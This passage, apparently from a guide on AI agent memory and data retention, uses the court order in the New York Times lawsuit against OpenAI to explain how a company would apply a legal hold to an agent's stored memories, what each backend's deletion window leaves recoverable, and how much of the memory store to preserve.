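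A court order can override a company's normal deletion rules. OpenAI normally deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days after a user removed them. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but the general duty to preserve new conversations lasted until 26 September 2025. Logs that OpenAI had already set aside under the order remained preserved.

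That order came from a court and covered chat logs. Companies often impose legal holds on themselves, and such a hold would affect an agent's memory in a similar way. The refund company would have to suspend routine deletion and consolidation and export its hosted versions, as it would at the start of an investigation. It would also have to postpone any erasure request that affects the evidence.

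Suppose Aster's lawyer writes to the company on the morning of 16 June. Under the rules in the retention table, the 24-hour logs are already gone. A deleted Google Cloud memory is recoverable until 02:00 the next morning, the LanceDB version for about another day, and the Anthropic version until 19 June. If the legal department takes a week to tell the engineers, only the 365-day revision is sure to survive. The engineers should therefore have a tested procedure for a legal hold ready.

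The company also has to decide how much to preserve. Keeping only the memories about Aster protects other customers' privacy, but it may make the agent's search impossible to repeat, because the search ranked them against every other memory in the store. If the read record shows what the search returned, the smaller copy may be enough. Otherwise, the company may need an encrypted copy of the whole store as it was on 10 June, with access limited to the investigators. The agent should never retrieve memories from this copy.

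When the hold ends, the company has to resume the deletions it suspended. If the hold delayed Ortiz's request, someone has to remember to carry it out.
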